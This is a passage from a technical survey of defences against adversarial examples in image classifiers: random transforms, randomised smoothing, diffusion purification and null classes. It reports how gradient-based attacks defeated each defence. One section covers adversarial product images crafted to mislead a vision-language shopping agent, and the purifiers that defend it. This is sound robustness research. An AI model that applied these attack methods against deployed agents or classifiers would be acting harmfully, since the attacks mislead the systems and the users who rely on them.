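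NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main results on ImageNet. With ten transformations per image, the network classified 65% of unaltered images correctly and 36% under attack. An ordinary network of the same type scored 76% and 0%. The paper's claimed 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network, a very weak baseline.

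Raff and colleagues tested BaRT more seriously than Xie and colleagues had tested their own defence, attacking it with both BPDA and EOT. For BPDA, they trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked whether these gradients were good enough for an effective attack. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it in 40 steps with perturbations of up to 16/255.

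| Gradient that the attacker used | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| From imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| True gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

An imitation network was the best stand-in for JPEG in the previous section, but it was the worst here. The imitation networks could move image content by only about 11 pixels, so they couldn't reproduce a crop that moves it much further. Errors also build up when the attacker multiplies the gradients of several imitations together. Most of the transformations had usable gradients, and the attacker did much better by using them. The 25.2% isn't comparable with the original 36%, because the data set and the network differ, but the gap between the rows shows how much the original kind of attack missed.

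Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They assembled 33 differentiable transformations and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each applied. They also improved the attack:

- Ordinary EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. They averaged the logits first and then used the margin, which made the gradients from different draws agree more closely.
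- They gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections.
- They replaced plain gradient steps with an optimiser that also takes the directions of earlier steps into account.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
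| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the new optimiser alone lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes together lowered it to 51%. AutoAttack did badly partly because it stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which may happen by chance when the model is random.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists BaRT among the few defences that have held up, citing 29% robustness on CIFAR-10 under a tailored attack. That figure seems to refer to the 29.9% in the table. But in the same comparison, PGD adversarial training kept 45.3% robustness, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images. On Imagenette it kept 37.1%, compared with 6.3% for the tuned defence.

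Combining the tuned defence with adversarial training didn't beat adversarial training alone either. The combination reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.7% on Imagenette. The improved attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach its full effect, and Sitawarin and colleagues had enough compute for only 50 per training example. The network therefore trained on weak perturbations, as the one with thermometer encoding had.

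NVIDIA also defended BaRT by arguing that attacking it takes too much computation. The original attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of its AI servers, and the company compared this to cryptography, where breaking a code is possible in principle but requires far too much computation. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, on the grounds that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The comparison with cryptography is also weak because a better loss function and optimiser removed most of BaRT's apparent protection on Imagenette.

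### Does learning to ignore the randomness undo the defence?

Random transformations make the network less accurate on ordinary images, so designers usually train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also undoes the defence. Let $t_\theta$ be the transformation for the random draw $\theta$. A classifier $F$ is invariant to the randomness if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

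Training on randomly transformed images weakens the defence because it pushes the classifier towards invariance to the transformations. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answers with or without them, including on adversarial examples.

In one worked example, the input is a single value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for one class or −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether the value is positive. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to the input. To compensate, the designer moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, which stands in for training. The designer then takes a majority vote over many draws of the random number.

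The table shows this for a random number with standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5. In the first row, the attacker lowers the mean of the positive class from 1 to 0.5, so 69.1% of that class's values stay above zero.

| Stage | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
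| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Threshold adjusted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence helps at first but the benefit disappears as accuracy recovers. They prove that this trade-off holds throughout their setting. By the usual measure, robust accuracy (the middle column), the defence never helps. It only adds errors, and in the last column an attack can't count as a success if the model already gets the input wrong.

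Their experiments on Imagenette, at 8/255, follow the same pattern. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a network's inputs, before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on unaltered images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, forcing a particular wrong label was almost impossible before training and much easier afterwards.

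The experiments broadly support the argument, but the worked example can't show that every random defence leaves a model no more robust than before. Its classifier is linear, and a majority vote over copies of an input with zero-mean Gaussian noise never changes a linear classifier's answers. A deep network can give wrong answers in small regions close to an image, and a vote over noisy copies can outweigh them. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues make an exception for this method, called randomised smoothing. They report finding no other evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, though it does hinder black-box ones.

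### Trying the same input again

Randomness also gives the attacker an opportunity that a fixed model doesn't. If a random model misclassifies an image with probability 0.2, the attacker can submit it again and again. The chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". The attacker only needs to be able to repeat a query easily, and doesn't need gradients, scores or any new optimisation.

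If a defender drew the random numbers once and reused them for every query, the model would get about 80 of 100 images like the one above right every time and the other 20 wrong every time. With new random numbers for each query, it would get only about 11 of the 100 right on all ten of an attacker's tries. Fixing the numbers can weaken the defence for a particular image, but on average it can't weaken it against an attacker who only repeats queries.

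Lucas and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. The version with new noise for each query was less robust to repeated attempts than the version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against a defence with random noise and with fixed noise, and found almost no difference once the vote used about five copies, even though a white-box attacker can tailor the perturbation to fixed noise. A second defence also gave nearly identical results with both kinds of noise. The exception was a purifier built on a diffusion model, whose accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra accuracy is real robustness or the result of random noise disrupting the attack.

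They recommend avoiding randomness in defences where possible, partly because a deterministic model is easier to test. An evaluator can pick a few directions around an image, try a grid of points along them and check whether PGD finds the same mistakes. On k-Winners-Take-All, which is deterministic, the grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable within the chosen directions, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92%.

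Researchers disagree about when an attack on a random model should count as a success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that an attack should count only if it fools the average prediction over many draws, because that average is the defence being tested. Under this rule, the image with an error probability of 0.2 would normally count as safe. The same error probability would count as a failure for a malware filter, because the attacker needs to get only one malicious file through. Evaluators therefore need to state how many tries the attacker gets.

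### Randomised smoothing

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen case studies that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. Randomised smoothing has such a reason, because the noise makes a mathematical proof possible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

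$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning class has probability $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ is the value that 90% of draws fall below. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

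The proof asks how much damage a perturbation $\delta$ can do. Adding $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, placed so that exactly a share $p$ of the original cloud lies on the correct side. After the move, the share on that side is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

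In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and the correct class still wins the vote. At length 0.64 the share falls to 50%, and beyond that the class may lose. No other classifier with the same $p$ can do worse, so the radius holds for any network. A defender who knows only $p$ cannot prove a larger radius.

The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

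The sampling error arises because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a value that $p$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The process took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the provable radius is only about 3.8σ.

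Predicting without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The classifier declines to answer if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of unaltered images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it decline more often by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

Repeated queries also weaken the guarantee slightly. Within the certified radius, each prediction has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong class, but over 1,000 independent tries the limit on the chance of at least one wrong class rises to 63%. The actual risk is much lower for images where the vote isn't close. Using the same noise every time, as Lucas and colleagues suggest, would stop repeated tries from helping, but it would also invalidate the proof, because an attacker could tailor the perturbation to the known noise.

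The other main drawback is lower accuracy. The network has to recognise images under noise much larger than the perturbations it is protected against, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The table gives their best ImageNet result for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
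|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These guarantees are for ℓ2 perturbations and imply little about ℓ∞ ones. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so moving every value by a third of one 8-bit step gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about the method.

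Later versions avoid training the classifier on noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes how they add noise to the input, remove most of it with a ready-made diffusion model and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. This lets the defender use a much stronger classifier, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which by itself classifies 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. That paper's tests on 250 images still showed a trade-off, as using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

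*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes part of the remaining loss to the diffusion model, which misestimates the noise it has to remove and so gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors gave the best certified ℓ2 accuracy reported up to September 2025 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

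## Does rebuilding the input with a generative model help?

Purification rebuilds the input with a generative model before it reaches the classifier. The model has learned from many photographs what natural images look like, so it might remove the perturbation and keep the real detail, whereas a filter removes fine detail indiscriminately.

Rebuilding the input depends on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images. A classifier is trained only on images from that region, so its outputs just outside it may be arbitrary. If an attack works by pushing an image slightly outside the region, moving the image back should undo the attack. This requires the generative model to assign low probability to adversarial images, and the more probable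 image it produces must still belong to the original class.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. It goes through the image in order and changes each value to the most probable one within a small distance of its current value. Its designers claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using BPDA to find allowed perturbations that still caused misclassification after the image was rebuilt.

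Defense-GAN is stricter, because the classifier only receives images that the defence's generator can produce. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, but some of that accuracy comes from the defence's imprecise search rather than from the principle. A perfect version would return the generator's own outputs unchanged, including the adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues found among them.

### How DiffPure works

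Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed the earlier failures on weak generative models and a lack of proper randomness. Their defence, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise step by step.

DiffPure first adds noise to the input. If $x_a$ is the attacked image, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy version is

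$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\;x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_{t^*}}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \beta_s).$$

The numbers $\beta_s$ set how much noise each step adds, and $t^*$ is the number of steps. A full run takes 1,000 steps and turns any image into pure noise. DiffPure stops after 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

It then removes the noise. At each step back, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$:

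$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Nie and colleagues treat time as continuous and use a numerical solver, but the solver's steps do essentially the same thing. The result goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases, so more noise hides more of the attack. It also hides more of the picture, and the diffusion model may then rebuild something from another class. They give a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$:

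$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ don't depend on it. The bound explains why too much noise is harmful, but it can't show that purification helps, because it is smallest when $t^* = 0$ and the defence does nothing. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the perturbation has a length of at most 3.5, and the second term alone is about 27.

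### Can noise hide the perturbation?

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a standard schedule in which $\beta$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The attacker's usual budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, on the scale from −1 to 1. The noise in each pixel value is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change, so the perturbation seems bound to disappear in it.

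But the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, while the random noise mostly cancels out. The linear classifier from earlier has 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.02. The noising step shrinks each of the attacker's changes from 0.063 to 0.059, and together they lower the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.059, or about 3.6. The noise typically moves the score by only 0.02 × 0.32 × √3,072, or about 0.35. Along the perturbation's direction, the attack is therefore about ten times as large as the noise.

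The noise alone therefore can't remove a coordinated perturbation. The denoising network may subtract the perturbation as noise or keep it as part of the picture. An attacker who can compute gradients through the network can search for perturbations that it keeps.

The same calculation shows why randomised smoothing can't certify a model at this budget with this much noise. Even with 100,000 noisy copies, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8 standard deviations of the noise, and the ℓ∞ perturbation is about ten standard deviations long. The standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only about three standard deviations, so purification should do much better against ℓ2 attacks.

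### Computing the gradient through the purifier

Every operation in DiffPure is differentiable, so an attacker could in principle apply the chain rule to the whole process. This is difficult because memory use grows with the number of denoising steps, as software normally stores the network's internal values at every step until the backward pass needs them.

Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method. It stores only the final image, then solves a second equation that retraces the path backwards and computes the gradient along the way. This gives the right gradient if the solver is perfect, but with a real solver the retraced path can drift from the original one.

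DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64% under AutoAttack using these gradients, with 20 random draws per gradient. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 65.24%. DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks it had not been trained for. Against one that slightly bends the image instead of changing its colours, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations.

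Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shorter surrogate process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate fits in memory, so ordinary software can differentiate it exactly. The attacker uses its gradient to create adversarial examples and tests them on the full defence. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack, the standard test, was also weaker than PGD here, leaving accuracy at 63.60% with the surrogate.

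A related defence, GDMP, did worse. It steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% when the attack used the surrogate. Against the surrogate attack, accuracy was 38.44% without steering and 6.88% when the steering used a different similarity measure. It makes sense that steering can hurt, because the input contains the perturbation.

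*DiffAttack* (2023) stores the process in segments to save memory. It also adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from a good reconstruction, which gives the attacker a signal before the end of the long chain. It reported 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) found the earlier evaluations of DiffPure still insufficient, partly because a surrogate doesn't supply the full gradient. It put the defence at 42.16%.

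Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient by checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving the image and the random noise at each step but none of the network's internal values.
2. Starting from the last step, reload the saved image and noise and run that one step again, this time keeping the internal values.
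3. Differentiate the step, multiply the result into the gradient so far and discard the internal values.
4. Move to the step before and repeat.

This needs only enough GPU memory to hold a single step's internal values, but roughly doubles the running time. The gradients matched those from ordinary differentiation to within about one part in a million. DiffPure kept 42.75%.

Du and colleagues also changed how they scored the attacks. To avoid counting chance successes, they saved the adversarial images, purified each one 50 times and used the average prediction. Scored this way, DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack was 61.57%, far above the published 46.88%, which suggests that the weaker scoring had overstated the attack's strength.

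| Gradient and attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in place of the purifier (BPDA) | 86.08% | Du and colleagues |
| Adjoint, PGD | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint, AutoAttack | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| Surrogate, AutoAttack | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffAttack, scored over 50 purifications | 61.57% | Du and colleagues |
| Surrogate, PGD | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
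| Exact, APGD | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |

The last two rows differ by four points, but each comes from about 510 images, so the choice of images alone could explain the gap. Most of the drop came from replacing the adjoint method, and exact gradients added little beyond a good surrogate.

On ImageNet at 4/255, attacks using exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, but these tests used only 100 images. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 77.65% accuracy, which fits the estimate that the ℓ2 budget is much smaller relative to the noise.

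These results reverse the original comparison with adversarial training. Under PGD, Lee and Kim measured 66.01% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 46.84% for DiffPure on the same architecture. Putting the purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but they measured it with adjoint gradients.

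### Why the identity fails as a stand-in

BPDA with the identity broke PixelDefend, but it is the weakest attack in the table. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attribute its failure on diffusion purifiers to the identity assumption. This attack assumes that a change to the input reaches the classifier more or less intact, which purifiers are designed to prevent.

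An example with two directions shows how much approximating the purifier by the identity when computing gradients can weaken an attack. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 10 per unit of change in direction A and by 1 per unit in direction B, and the purifier removes 99% of any change in A but only 20% of any change in B. The slopes through the purifier are then 0.1 and 0.8, so the attacker should push almost entirely along B. With the identity approximation, the attacker computes slopes of 10 and 1 and pushes almost entirely along A, where the purifier removes most of the change. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 then raises the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.81 in the best direction.

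The identity worked on rounding and JPEG because those filters pass most changes through on average. The better a purifier removes the perturbations that fool the bare classifier, the worse the identity approximates it, and the more robust it looks under BPDA.

An energy-based purifier shows the same problem. It uses a network that assigns low energy to natural images, and moves the input towards lower energy in 1,500 small, noisy steps. *Stochastic Security* reported 54.9% accuracy for it under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother internal functions so that the exact gradient would be reliable. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA but 6.08% when the attack used the exact gradient.

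### What have defenders claimed since?

Several newer purifiers report better figures, though often under attacks that are known to be weak on this kind of defence.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure does. To keep the picture recognisable, it pulls the image during denoising towards a random point at a set distance from the input, far enough away to avoid restoring the perturbation. It stops pulling before denoising ends, because otherwise the diffusion model rebuilds the perturbation and robust accuracy drops to nearly zero. Purification takes fewer than 38 steps and about one second per ImageNet image.

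On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues' defence kept 59.52% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients, which is a serious test. This was the best result for a diffusion purifier in their comparison, though adversarially trained networks of the same architecture kept about 65%. Their ImageNet claim is weaker. They report 44.23% at 4/255 as a record, 2.07 points above Lee and Kim's purifier, but their figure comes from AutoAttack and Lee and Kim's comes from PGD. On CIFAR-10, their defence scored more than 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so testing both purifiers with the same attack could easily remove the lead. Both ImageNet figures are also far below that of the leading adversarially trained model. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to their defence to future work.

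Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) avoid randomness altogether in *PurSAMERE*. Their purifier searches near the input for an image that a denoising model reconstructs well after noise is added, using the same noise samples every time. They report 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but the attack was BPDA with the identity. They list DiffPure at 42.2% under an attack they label BPDA, a figure taken from *ADBM*. Du and colleagues measured DiffPure at 86.08% under identity BPDA, so the 42.2% almost certainly comes from a much stronger attack. Until somebody attacks the new purifier with its own gradient, the 69.08% is weak evidence of its robustness.

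*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) rejects the adjoint method for overstating robustness and tests its purifier with surrogate gradients. This is reasonable because the surrogate came close to the exact gradient on DiffPure, but it may not come as close on a different purifier.

*TARO* (2026) also tests defences against an attack from DiffBreak, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over the image. The attack limits these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound. They resemble natural variation, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them. DiffPure with a newer diffusion model fell to 0.0%, as did a purifier that denoises in one step. *TARO* reports that its own defence held up better, on 64 images. The 0.0% isn't comparable with the 42.75%, because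 the attacker has a different budget. According to Talluri, DiffBreak also showed that earlier evaluations had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws, and that a majority vote over several purified copies fails too.

### Purifiers for the screens that AI agents read

A newer use of purification is protecting AI agents that act on what they see on a screen. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an agent built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to pick a named product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable.

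The main defence was DC-4, a four-step version of a published diffusion purifier that adds more noise in the parts of the image the model attends to. A variant, DC-4⁺, also adds more noise elsewhere. Lin and colleagues compared them with JPEG at quality 60 and with a diffusion purifier that uses the same noise level everywhere. They used two attackers, one that didn't know about the purifier and one that optimised its attack through it.

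| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Defence unknown | Defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Uniform noise | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The purifiers clearly beat JPEG in both columns. The last column is a better test than identity BPDA because the attacker had the true gradient through the denoiser. But the attack, run on 60 pages, averaged only two random draws per step over 60 steps. Lin and colleagues rightly call the purifiers' figures upper bounds.

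They also tested the method from Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which estimates how far each image is from the natural distribution and adds more noise the further away it is. The paper reports gains in both ordinary and robust accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack. On the web-shop pages, however, the estimate hardly changed when the photograph contained a smooth, visible perturbation. The method kept 56.7% against an attacker who didn't know about it, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by the same amount. It was meant for small changes and did much better against them, keeping 84.7% against perturbations of 8/255 on photographs containing text, compared with 87.6% for DC-4.

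This is a direct problem for the original hypothesis, because a generative model that treats a perturbation as natural content can't reliably measure how far the image has moved from the natural distribution.

Published purifiers often shrink the input to 256 × 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image first lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points without any attack, while purifying overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0.

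### What explains the robustness that remains?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With DiffPure in front of it, accuracy is about 42%, even when the attack uses exact gradients. This may be because the purifier removes some perturbations, because its randomness provides protection, or because the attacks stopped too early.

The best evidence that purifiers really remove adversarial perturbations comes from comparing purifiers trained on different images. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Accuracy was 82.75% on unaltered images but only 7.65% under attack. With a model trained on CINIC-10, a collection that includes CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 90.43% on unaltered images and 37.89% under attack. Both purifiers add noise, but only the one trained on images like the classifier's gave much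 protection. The energy-based purifier also supports this conclusion, since it added noise at 1,500 steps and still failed.

Randomness still matters, though less than the first tests suggested. Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% accuracy under attack with their random sampler and 39.86% with one that adds no noise while denoising. Lee and Kim made a similar comparison using a stronger attack. With 100 noising steps, the random sampler kept 44.77% accuracy and the usually deterministic one 37.15%. With 200 steps, they were about equal. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore seems to have come from randomness disrupting a weak attack.

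A large part of the 42% depends on the attacker not knowing in advance the noise added at the start. Hoang and colleagues cite tests by Liu and colleagues in which the attacker knew every random number the purifier would use. Accuracy fell to 16.8% with the random sampler and 4.98% with the deterministic one. This dependence isn't necessarily gradient masking, because a defender can keep drawing new noise, and the exact-gradient attack had to find perturbations that work on average over the draws. But for most images, an attacker who knows the draw can find an allowed perturbation that survives it, so the purifier doesn't reliably return an attacked image to its original class.

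*ADBM*'s measurements at different noise levels fit both explanations, because more noise hides more of the perturbation and also makes the outcome less predictable for the attacker. Increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

Some of the 42% accuracy probably remains only because the attacks stopped too early, but nobody knows how much. PGD and APGD with exact gradients agree to within one percentage point, and *ADBM* arrived at nearly the same number, which supports the figure. But Du and colleagues used only 100 steps with 20 random draws each, and even that can take several days. The learned compression filter CRDR, which is much faster to attack, lost most of its remaining accuracy at 8/255 when the attack was extended from 10 to 400 steps. Running the exact-gradient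 attack on DiffPure with several times as many steps and draws would show whether its accuracy has levelled off.

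## What is a null class, and how is it trained?

A null class is an extra output, added to a classifier's usual $K$, that lets it reject an input instead of labelling it. The designer trains the network to choose this output for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, including adversarial examples. Filters and purifiers, by contrast, try to recover the right answer from an attacked image.

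### Why an ordinary classifier labels everything

Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a digit classifier has to divide its probability among the ten digits even if the image shows a shoe or pure static. It could indicate uncertainty by giving each digit about 0.1, but it often doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 59.8%, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks. They again attribute it to linearity. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves in the same direction, so the scores become more extreme further from the training data.

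In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Matthew Roos (2020) illustrates the problem using three-pixel images, which can be plotted as points in a cube. A "down ramp" is two neighbouring pixels with values near 2/3 and 1/3, and an "up ramp" has the same values in reverse. Each ramp can occupy the left or right pair of pixels, and each pixel can vary by up to 0.05. Genuine ramps fill only 0.2% of the cube. A network trained on ramps alone still divided the whole cube between "up" and "down", and parts of the "up" region lay close to genuine down ramps. When Roos replaced half the training images with random noise labelled "null", the two ramp regions shrank to fit closely around the genuine ramps.

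Adversarial perturbations are small, so the null region has to begin very close to the real images to include adversarial examples. But new real images also differ slightly from the training images, and if the null region begins too close, it will include them too.

### Threshold, detector or extra class

The simplest way to reject inputs is to set a confidence threshold. The network keeps its $K$ outputs, and the designer discards any answer whose probability is below a chosen value. This works when the network splits its probability between known classes, but adversarial examples often get a wrong label with high confidence, like the panda image that was classified as a gibbon.

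A separate detector is a second model or test used to judge whether the classifier's answer is reliable. Feature squeezing is one example. The attacker then has to get past both systems, but can optimise against them at the same time.

A trained null class is part of the classifier, and its logit goes into the same softmax as the others. Suppose an altered image gets a logit of 8 for "seven", 2 for "one" and very low values for the other digits. Without a null class, "seven" has a probability of 0.998 and passes any reasonable confidence threshold. If the network also has a null class with a logit of 10, NULL gets a probability of 0.88 and "seven" only 0.12.

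The idea is older than the study of adversarial examples. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, applied it to digit recognition. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional "rubbish class" as an extra output with a constant value. If that constant is a logit $c$, the probability of rubbish is

$$P(\text{rubbish} \mid x) = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + \sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

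The network assigns an input to the rubbish class only if every other logit is below $c$. Noise and adversarial examples often produce one very large logit, and the network can't assign such inputs to the rubbish class unless it is also trained to keep its logits low on them.

In an early attempt at such training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, without losing accuracy on real digits. One gradient step from a noise image was still enough to fool the network.

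Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried adding a class for "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which a network labels with near certainty. They generated these images by making random changes and keeping those that raised the network's confidence. They then retrained the network with the images in the extra class, generated new images to fool the retrained network, and repeated the process. On MNIST, the new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set.

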